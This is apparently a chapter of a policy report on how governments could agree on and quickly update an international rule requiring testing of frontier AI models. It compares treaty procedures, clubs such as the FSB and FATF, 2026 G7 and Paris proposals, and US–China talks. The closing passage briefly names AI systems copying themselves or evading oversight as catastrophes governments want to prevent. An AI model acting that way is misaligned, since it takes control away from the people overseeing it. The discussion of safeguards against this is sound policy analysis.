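Tacit acceptance isn't always quick, though. Four sets of amendments to the safety convention, adopted between May 2016 and May 2018, all took effect on 1 January 2020, according to i-law. That was about 43 months after the first set was adopted and about 19 months after the last. The IMO gives amendments a shared start date so that shipowners and shipyards have fewer changeover dates to plan for. An AI treaty could choose a shorter interval, but companies would have less time to prepare.

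The World Health Organization (WHO) lets each state opt out of its International Health Regulations, which bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. The World Health Assembly adopted amendments on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. The United States rejected them in July 2025, so they do not bind it, but its rejection did not delay them for other states. The same Assembly's Pandemic Agreement, however, is still not open for signature.

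ICAO allows something similar. A government that doesn't follow a standard must notify the organisation of the difference, within 60 days if the standard amends an existing one. This is useful in aviation because foreign airlines then know what to expect when they fly to that country. It would be less useful for AI, since knowing that a country does not test its models would not make those models safer.

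### A fixed treaty with adjustable numbers

Governments dealt with damage to the ozone layer in two steps. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) committed them mainly to research and cooperation, and entered into force in September 1988 after 20 ratifications. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on particular chemicals and a way to change those limits without ratification.

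*Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the procedure. The secretariat sends out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the parties meet. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments.

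The original rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest consumers a collective veto. The text from UNEP shows that a 1990 amendment replaced this condition with the two separate majorities, which gave developing countries as a group the power to block a change. The parties have never needed to vote, because they have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped them reach consensus, since no single government could expect to win concessions by holding out.

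The testing rule could have a similar safeguard. A new threshold might need a majority of the states that host frontier developers and a majority of all the others. But if there are only two or three host states, a majority means two of them, so one government could often block the change. The Montreal rule works partly because each of its two groups contains dozens of countries.

The parties used both adjustment and ratification at their June 1990 meeting in London, which allows an unusually direct comparison. They adjusted the limits on chemicals the protocol already covered and adopted an amendment that added others. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment needed ratification and did not enter into force until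 August 1992, more than 25 months after the meeting. By July 1993, 65 parties had ratified it, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, while the adjustments already bound every party.

The fast procedure can therefore change only how strictly the protocol controls a chemical it already lists. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to set a similar limit. Raising a required test score would clearly be an adjustment, but extending the testing rule to models that companies use only internally would impose a new duty, which governments would probably insist on ratifying.

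### Giving a technical body power over thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a single official could change a threshold for AI training overnight. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24. All countries could join, but the treaty's Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China.

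The decision rules are as follows:

- A technical body, led by a Director-General whom the council appoints for four years, proposes changes to thresholds and safeguards.
- The Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.
- The council takes its own decisions by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.
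- The council can amend the treaty itself by consensus. Other parties can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council doesn't need their agreement.
- A state can withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which it must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that their treaty can respond fastest if few parties have to agree to a change. Their draft would be very fast in an emergency, but the old threshold would return after 30 days unless Washington and Beijing both wanted to keep the new one. The other members would have to accept amendments they had no vote on, giving up much more control than the Montreal Protocol requires. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

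Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the limit in the draft would need regular updating to fall at the same rate.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how regulators in several countries chose 10^26 calculations as the point at which a model deserves extra scrutiny. They intended to raise this threshold over time so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. This keeps the burden on smaller companies low, but a model that needed close scrutiny one year could escape it the next, even though it was no less dangerous.

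A technical body could update a threshold quickly only if it knew which of these purposes the threshold served. If the treaty did not specify the purpose, every update would reopen the argument about what the rule was for. The testing rule is meant to catch dangerous abilities, so its threshold should not rise just because the best models have improved.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) doubted that an ordinary international organisation could keep its standards current, because international standard-setting tends to be slow and models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They suggested that such an organisation might need to work with faster expert bodies and use expedited procedures. They also saw a trade-off between speed and a broad range of perspectives, and thought smaller groups might have to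 deal with urgent risks at first. They left open which procedures would be both legitimate and effective.

### Changing one threshold in three ways

Past cases give a rough idea of how much time each procedure takes once governments or a council have adopted a text.

| Change | How it became binding | Months from adoption to legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the IMO council, 1993 | Ratification by two-thirds of members | 108 |
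| New chemicals in the Montreal Protocol, 1990 | Ratification by 20 parties | 25 |
| Ship safety amendments, 2016–18 | Tacit acceptance | 19 to 43 |
| Health regulations, 2024 | Individual right to opt out | 16 |
| Tighter limits in the Montreal Protocol, 1990 | Decision binding all parties | 8 |
| Ban on battery cargo, 2016 | ICAO council decision | 1 |

Suppose 100 states have joined the testing rule, and evaluators discover that the agreed tests miss the most dangerous hacking abilities. The parties need better tests and a new threshold. Experts take three months to prepare the proposal, regardless of how the parties then decide on it.

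Under consensus with ratification, governments get six months' notice and then need perhaps a year to agree. Two-thirds of them must then ratify, and if each takes three years on average, as in the earlier calculation, the 67th ratification comes after about 40 months. Under tacit acceptance, governments get the same notice, vote at a meeting a month later, and wait 18 months, the lower end of the IMO's usual range, for the change to take effect. A council could consult governments for a month, vote at a meeting the next month, and give companies one more month to prepare.

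| Stage | Consensus and ratification | Tacit acceptance | Council vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the proposal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Notifying or consulting governments | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Reaching a decision | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting for legal force | 40 | 18 | 1 |
| **Total months** | **61** | **28** | **6** |

The year allowed for consensus is the least certain figure, because the talks could also fail. The wait for ratification depends heavily on how many states must ratify. If 20 were enough, the wait would fall to about eight months and the total to 29 months, almost the same as under tacit acceptance. But the new threshold would bind only those 20 states at first, whereas tacit acceptance would bind every state that had not objected. If the threshold took effect about eight months after adoption, as under the Montreal Protocol, the total in the middle column would fall from 28 months to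 18.

AI changes quickly enough for these differences to matter. If the testing rule used training computation as its threshold and the threefold annual decline continued, a threshold that was right when work began would be about 1.7 times too high after six months, 13 times too high after 28 months, and about 270 times too high after 61 months. Any amendment would have to allow for this decline, or its threshold would already be too high when it took effect.

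One way to anticipate progress is to set a schedule. The original Montreal Protocol set out several years of cuts in advance, so the parties didn't have to vote on each one. A computation threshold could likewise fall by two-thirds every year unless the council decided otherwise. The council would then need to act only when progress was faster or slower than expected. A schedule would not work for a list of tests, because nobody can plan a test for a danger that evaluators have yet to discover.

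Even the council's six months is a long time in AI, as the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research between February and August 2026 showed. Half of those six months goes to preparing the proposal, and no voting rule would shorten that preparation. A permanent technical staff already testing new models could shorten it, as could emergency powers like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

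### The founding treaty

States must first agree to a fast procedure, usually in a treaty that takes effect slowly. Governments adopted the 1974 convention on safety at sea that November, but it did not enter into force until May 1980. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes and later monitor compliance, but warns that building such institutions may take years or decades.

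Neither tacit acceptance nor a council would shorten this first delay, which for the testing rule would last until 2034 on the Council of Europe's timetable. Either one would only keep the rule from falling further behind after that.

A fast procedure can make the founding treaty harder to negotiate. A government that gives up the right to refuse later changes risks more by joining, so it has more reason to argue over the council's seats, powers and voting rule before it ratifies. Drafters can reassure governments by limiting what the council may change, but the fast procedure then covers less.

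National law may limit the powers a government can hand to an international body. In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The court held that the decision was not American law, and saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make American law without Congress. The parties' decision was not one of the protocol's formal adjustments, so the case doesn't settle whether a council could change the testing rule for American companies. Congress could reduce the doubt by passing a statute requiring a US agency to apply each new threshold.

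States also choose whether to accept duties beyond what they originally agreed to. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear material, but each state had to accept it separately. By June 2025, 144 states allowed these inspections, according to Scher and colleagues.

### A fast procedure that governments did not use

The IMO's talks on greenhouse gases are the clearest recent example of states stopping a fast procedure before it finished. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard with a charge on ships' emissions. The committee planned to add it by tacit acceptance to MARPOL, an existing treaty on pollution from ships, so that it could take effect in 2027.

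When governments met to adopt the framework that October, some proposed requiring explicit acceptance instead. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* explains that two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of the world's tonnage, would then have had to formally accept the rules. This would have brought back the kind of requirement that stopped the safety amendments of the 1960s. The shipping association BIMCO (2025) reports that many states supported the proposal while others insisted on the usual procedure. Several governments had also questioned whether MARPOL could contain an economic measure, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that it could if the parties decided to include one.

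Delegates voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, according to Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell. The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not vote on the framework. In talks before that meeting, several delegations had argued that mandatory contributions fell outside the relevant part of MARPOL (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)).

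The committee at the UN shipping talks approved an outline for a new text that weakens the original measures and leaves the emissions targets open, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Carbon Brief reports that most parties supported the original framework, but a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked it in 2025. The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

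The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. According to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), forcing a vote at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. This is a serious argument, because the IMO relies on governments to enforce its rules. But avoiding votes to preserve unity also lets states with enough influence bring back something close to a consensus requirement in a body whose rules allow a vote.

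A proposal to add the testing rule to an existing treaty would probably raise the same dispute about scope. A new treaty with an explicit mandate over AI models would avoid that dispute but would take longer to set up. Neither route would prevent governments from delaying a vote they expected to damage the organisation.

### Opt-outs and commercial interest

Letting states opt out makes a fast procedure easier to accept, but a new threshold would achieve little if the United States and China opted out. The tonnage clause in the ship safety convention deals with a version of this problem by letting states with a large enough share of shipping block a change for everyone. Computing power for AI is much more concentrated than shipping, so a similar clause might let the United States block a change alone.

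Shipping and aviation also have a strong commercial reason to follow common rules. An airline that ignores safety standards may lose the right to land abroad, and a foreign port can detain a ship that breaks the rules. Shipowners and airlines save money if the same certificate is valid everywhere. AI companies would also gain from common test methods, but a stricter threshold could delay a developer's most valuable product while a rival in another country kept selling its own.

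States could try to create the missing incentive. Ho and colleagues suggest states might restrict imports of AI from countries without certified rules, much as they refuse flights from countries that do not meet ICAO's requirements. Belfield would make access to the most advanced AI chips conditional on compliance. Import restrictions could affect American and Chinese developers if enough large markets joined. Limits on chips would put heavy pressure on countries that buy them, but far less on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

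## Could a small group of like-minded states make the rules?

Governments that can't get a fast procedure through the UN could begin with a club, a small group of states that agree on rules and may later admit others. A club that fights money laundering once agreed on new standards in seven weeks, and more than 200 countries and territories have since promised to follow its rules. But the United States helped found that club, and American banking gives its rules much of their force. Each of the AI clubs that leaders and executives proposed in 2026 lacks either the support of the governments that host the main developers or a way to make those developers comply.

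### Starting with the most willing

A club's founders already want roughly the same thing, so they have less to argue about than the members of a broad body do. They can extend their rules in several ways. Members may review each other's laws and publish the results, which embarrasses governments that fall behind. They may refuse to buy from companies that break the rules. Or they may control something outsiders need, such as advanced chips or AI models, and share it only with states that comply.

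In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that the order in which states join affects how demanding the rules become. If everyone takes part from the beginning, the least willing governments weaken the agreement to what they will accept. If the most willing states begin alone instead, they can adopt a strict rule, and others join when they come to prefer membership on those terms to staying outside. The resulting agreement is deeper, meaning that it changes its members' behavior more than an agreement that included everyone from the start would.

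In an invented example, nine states hold positions at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 on the earlier scale, where 0 means no testing rule and 100 means a rule that covers almost every new model. Under consensus, all nine could agree only on a rule below 20, because the state at 10 would prefer no rule to one above 20. The states at 70, 80 and 90 could instead form a club with a rule at 80. The states at 50 and 60 would join because they are closer to 80 than to 0. The state at 40 would be indifferent, and those at 10, 20 and 30 would stay out.

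States that join the club later might want to weaken its rule, but if changes require consensus, the founders can refuse. The same requirement makes it hard for a broad body to adopt a strict rule in the first place.

The club can bring in more members by putting pressure on states outside it. Suppose exclusion from the club's markets is as bad for a government as a rule 25 points further from that government's position. The states at 30 and 40 would then join, but those at 10 and 20 would still refuse.

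The example's main weakness as a guide to AI is that it treats all states as equally important. If most frontier developers are in the state at 10, a rule at 80 without that state may prevent less harm than a rule at 15 with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explain how a club can become both large and demanding, but such a club can still lack the states that matter most for AI.

### The Financial Stability Board

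The G20, a group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation after the banking crisis. It replaced a smaller forum that the G7 had founded ten years earlier. According to the FSB (2026), its members include national authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and it reaches about 70 more through six regional groups. Non-members in those groups can comment on the board's work but have no vote. The FSB has appointed the governor of Saudi Arabia's central bank to advise on how the groups could contribute more.

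The board decides by consensus, and its standards have no legal force, so each member's regulators have to write them into national rules. Members agree to regular peer reviews and to an assessment of their financial system every five years by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. A government that fails to apply a standard faces criticism from other regulators, but the board cannot fine it.

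In September 2013 the G20 asked for a standard on how much the largest banks should hold in shares and debt that could absorb their losses if they failed. The Financial Stability Board published the final version 26 months later. Most of the banks had to comply from January 2019, but those from emerging economies, in practice Chinese banks, had until 2025. That was slow, but the UN's cybercrime committee took five years to get a treaty adopted, and the treaty still needed ratification.

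ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, wants to copy this approach for AI. It proposes a narrow set of binding rules for the most extreme cross-border risks and voluntary arrangements for the rest. The binding rules would apply only to systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. It argues that after 2008 governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. In fact, the main post-crisis rules on capital also covered smaller international banks, though the largest did face extra requirements. The comparison also supports soft law more than a treaty, because national regulators made the banking standards binding.

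The board has already had to deal with frontier AI. In April 2026 it was collecting information from members about the cyber risks of Mythos, a model from Anthropic, according to Claims Journal (2026). On 31 August its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked authorities to make the safe release of such models a priority. The FSB was still considering what it could do within its mandate. After more than four months of work, a group of only 24 countries and jurisdictions had issued a warning but had not set a standard.

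### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989 to combat money laundering. It began with 16 members and published 40 recommendations nine months later. After the attacks of September 2001, the members took seven weeks to agree on eight more about terrorist financing. The UN Security Council had acted on the same subject in 17 days, but the task force could also check whether governments complied.

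Experts from other countries examine each government's laws and visit to see whether they work. The task force publishes the results and gives countries with serious failings time to improve. If they don't, it puts them on a public list. The first list, in June 2000, named 15 countries and territories, and the task force added eight more in 2001. By October 2006 it had removed all 23 because they had made enough changes.

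A listing hurts because banks and investors become more cautious about the country, though the task force has no power to order them to. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being put on the milder of the two current lists reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) treats the task force as proof that a standard can be voluntary in law but not in practice.

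FATF's history fits the theory of starting small quite well. It now has about 40 members, including China, which joined in 2007. Nine regional bodies extend its rules to most of the world. Its recommendations became more detailed as it grew. But governments have found it easier to pass laws than to make them work. In a 2022 review, FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had adequate laws and procedures, up from 36 per cent in 2012, though many still struggled to use them effectively.

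| Text | Request or trigger | Agreed | Time taken | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First FATF recommendations | July 1989 | April 1990 | 9 months | Evaluation by other countries, public lists from 2000 |
| FATF recommendations on terrorist financing | September 2001 | October 2001 | 7 weeks | Evaluation by other countries, public lists |
| FSB standard for the largest banks | September 2013 | November 2015 | 26 months | Peer review, national regulators |
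| G7 Hiroshima code for AI developers | May 2023 | October 2023 | 5 months | Companies' own reports |

A similar list for AI could name countries that let companies release models without independent testing, but it would probably hurt them less. Banks avoid listed countries partly because regulators punish careless banks. In 2012, for example, HSBC agreed to pay the American authorities $1.9 billion over failures in its controls on money laundering and sanctions. A hospital or software company that uses an untested model faces no such penalty, so the club would also need a rule on what its members' companies and public bodies may buy.

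### The Hiroshima code and the network of institutes

The G7's code of conduct is the clearest example of a club acting quickly on AI. It asks companies to identify and reduce risks before and after they release advanced systems, and recommends independent external testing as one way to do so. This covers part of the testing rule, but the code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable and gives no one the power to stop a release.

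The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a system for reporting on the code in February 2025, 15 months after the G7 finished the text. About 20 organisations had taken part by that April. They answer questions about their own practices, and readers have to take most of the answers on trust. The G7 saved time on drafting mainly by leaving out the threshold, the inspectors and the penalties, the parts states would find hardest to negotiate.

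A second group is developing test methods. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU planned for national AI safety institutes to share evaluation data and develop cross-border testing guidelines, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The group's ten founding members, which included the United States but not China, first met that November. In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

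The network's members have tested the same models together, partly to learn why evaluators in different countries get different results. States would need this work for the testing rule, because a government will accept a foreign evaluator's result only if it trusts the method. But the network can't require a company to hand over a model, so its members depend on national law or the company's consent for access.

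### The proposals at the G7 summit

The heads of the leading AI companies proposed more ambitious clubs at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. Other governments had just seen how much they depended on Washington. On 12 June the United States put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both worldwide to comply.

Five days later, at a private lunch with the leaders, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excluded China. Hassabis also wanted an American standards body to work closely with other democracies.

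OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards, analyse risks impartially and give governments a place to cooperate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described it as a space for democratic countries and said common standards could help them keep their access to frontier models (Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). A similar body for technology could set standards without a treaty and leave enforcement to national regulators. But the FSB is useful partly because China is a member, and a forum for democracies would exclude China.

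The lunch produced no binding commitments. In their joint statement, G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)).

### Altman's offer of access

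In early July, Altman published a more detailed plan in the Financial Times. A forum led by the United States would set standards and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* explains that the forum would certify countries and companies and reward those certified with access to frontier models and markets. Altman's wording could allow China to join if it followed the rules, whereas in June Lehane had spoken only of democracies.

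Access to models is a strong incentive for states that buy AI. It does much less to restrain the companies that make AI, because a developer doesn't need anyone's permission to use its own model. Altman wrote that the forum could govern the labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race, but for American labs, the US government would have to enforce the forum's decisions. Inspectors would also need access to data centres, where companies train models with little outside scrutiny.

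The incentive is weaker if buyers can go elsewhere. A country without certification might turn to Chinese models, some of which anyone can download, and the club would lose a customer without making the world safer. Certification could also favour the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff to get through it.

Brookings wanted the G7 to accept the executives' offer, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and that the result was enforceable. In OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presented safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the groundwork for a global framework led by the United States.

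But the US government has rejected the role the executives have in mind for it. At the UN in September, President Trump opposed any international scheme to govern AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The US might still lead a looser group on testing or access, since such a group would not need authority over American companies, but the group could not make the testing rule binding on them.

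### The appeal from Norway and Finland

The September call for mandatory testing took the opposite approach, starting with states that mostly use frontier models rather than build them. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, initiated the call, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

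The states behind the appeal moved quickly. On 16 September Støre was discussing AI with foreign colleagues after a researcher at Anthropic publicly warned about the pace of development. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). The appeal came out five days later and had the support of 21 countries by the next day (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

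The theory predicts this for a club that requires little of its members. Signing a text without legal force committed a government to almost nothing. In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor of AI, said the text had no real power. The signatories are also not especially like-minded. They include Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. At the launch, Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries among them. The signatories might find it much harder to agree on who should test a model than to agree that models should be tested.

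Some of them went further in Paris on 9 November by signing the Paris Call. The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, alongside ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They want the network of institutes to help make results comparable between countries.

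The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and accepted the need for independent evaluation. This brings two leading American developers into a group that their government has not joined. Their obligations in practice still depend on each national authority, and a company that breaks its promise could damage its reputation but would not lose its right to sell.

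Carney has kept pushing for something broader. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he called the absence of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). He proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. He and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed the day before to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian account of their meeting included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

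| Proposal | Who would take part | What members would do | Pressure on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hassabis, June | Coalition led by the United States | Set common rules and share access to models | Exclusion of China from the chip trade |
| Altman, June | Forum of democracies | Agree on testing standards | Less certain access to models |
| Altman, July | Certified countries and companies | Follow the forum's rules | No access to models or markets |
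| Støre and Stubb, September | Any state that endorses the appeal | Support mandatory testing and explore a new institution | None |
| Paris Call, November | States, companies and civil society groups | Share test methods and publish results | None so far, though Macron wants to restrict market access |

### Reaching developers from outside

Because the United States and China were absent from the September appeal, The Hague Insider asked in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) whether rules made this way could ever be effective. Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, think a coalition could usefully start without the two powers (*We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, 2026). They want an international agency that would support common test standards, collect incident reports and help governments to regulate, and they name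 France, India, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom among the countries that could begin. They write that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not hold up the process at the outset.

An agency of that kind could do much of its work without the United States or China. Binding American and Chinese companies is harder, and the most obvious method is to control their access to members' markets. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wants every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

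Whether this works depends on what the club requires. Suppose a model earns the same revenue each month for six months before a newer one replaces it. Independent testing takes a month, and the club's members account for 30 per cent of the company's sales. If the club requires a test only for models sold in its territory, the company can launch there a month late, losing 0.3 months of worldwide revenue. Customers in the club get a tested model, but the company has already released it untested everywhere else, and a criminal abroad can use it to attack a hospital in a member state.

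The club could instead shut out any company that releases an untested model anywhere. Delaying the worldwide launch would cost the company one month of revenue, while losing the club's markets would cost 1.8 months, so it would do better to comply. For the threat to work, the club's share of the company's sales has to exceed the length of the test divided by the time the model stays on sale, which here is one-sixth. If a replacement arrives after two months instead of six, the club needs half of the company's sales. Faster progress therefore weakens the threat, though a shorter test would strengthen it.

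The calculation leaves out some serious problems. A rival that skips the test could win customers during the month's delay. The US government might retaliate with tariffs, or by cutting members off from American models, as it briefly did in June. And the club can't use market access to regulate a model that a company uses only for its own research.

Some states outside the two powers control a scarce input. The Netherlands, which signed both the September appeal and the Paris Call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Refusing to sell those machines would restrict future chip production but leave existing data centres running. ASML also relies on American technology, so the Dutch government could hardly use that control against the United States for long.

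A club could also try to develop advanced AI itself. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sets out how several countries might do this together. The members could then apply the testing rule to their own models from the start and offer customers an alternative to American and Chinese ones. But they would need years of heavy spending to catch up, and the rule would still not apply to their competitors.

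States outside the club can form another one. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded a body at a conference in Shanghai, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. In the example with nine states, joining was attractive because a government that rejected the club's rule had to manage alone. If a second club offers that government technology on easier terms, the first has to relax its rule or accept that fewer states will join.

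## Could the United States and China settle the rules first?

None of the AI clubs that leaders and executives proposed in 2026 had both the United States and China as willing members. An agreement between just those two would be the smallest that could bind most frontier developers, and other states could join later. In 2026 the two governments took about two months to arrange a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but neither has accepted a binding rule. When the United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, they took longer to agree with each other than with everyone else.

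### The case for two signatures

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI. If each government applied the testing rule to the companies on its territory, an agreement between the two would cover almost every model above the threshold. A UN treaty would need both governments to achieve the same coverage, and would also take time to negotiate with the 191 other member states.

The two countries' rules already overlap on incident reporting. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, and China's rules also require rapid reporting. Companies would have to do little more under a pact to share these reports. But California's reports go to a state agency, so the federal government would need a way to get them before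 it could share them with China.

A treaty between only two states could still be slow, because if the United States or China ratified late, no other state's ratification could take its place. An American president can conclude some agreements without the Senate, which would shorten the wait, but Congress would probably still have to pass a law for the testing rule.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

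Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they created boards to manage trade and other business, but these seemed to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room", according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. News of planned talks on AI came out on 21 July (Asia Times, 2026).

On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident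 channel*, 2026). By mid-November, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, which is close to what the testing rule covers. But in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Three days before the leaders met again, his administration tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

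That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, and each side described it differently. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Xinhua account doesn't mention guardrails, an incident channel or an agreement on military decisions.

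Bessent announced the military agreement the next day, in a television interview. He first described it as keeping humans involved in "any military decisions" and then as ruling out autonomy in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone that chose its own target might violate the first version but not the second. No joint text records either version, and a week later neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower promise, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts.

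None of this appears to be binding. States can make binding oral agreements if they intend to, but neither government has claimed to have created a legal duty, and a promise to hold talks does not restrict what companies can release. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they still have to settle tariff cuts there.

Observers disagree about whether the dialogue should be more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to lead to limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that this would wrongly treat the talks as an arms control negotiation. It says even agreeing on red lines for managing a crisis would be too ambitious for the next phase. The results so far support Brookings' caution. The two governments moved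 much faster than the UN did in forming its AI panel, but have agreed on less.

### A pact that does not depend on trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes a pact for governments that expect each other to cheat. Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. She thinks the United States and China could agree on a short list of catastrophes that neither wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves, evade oversight or help someone carry out a biological attack.

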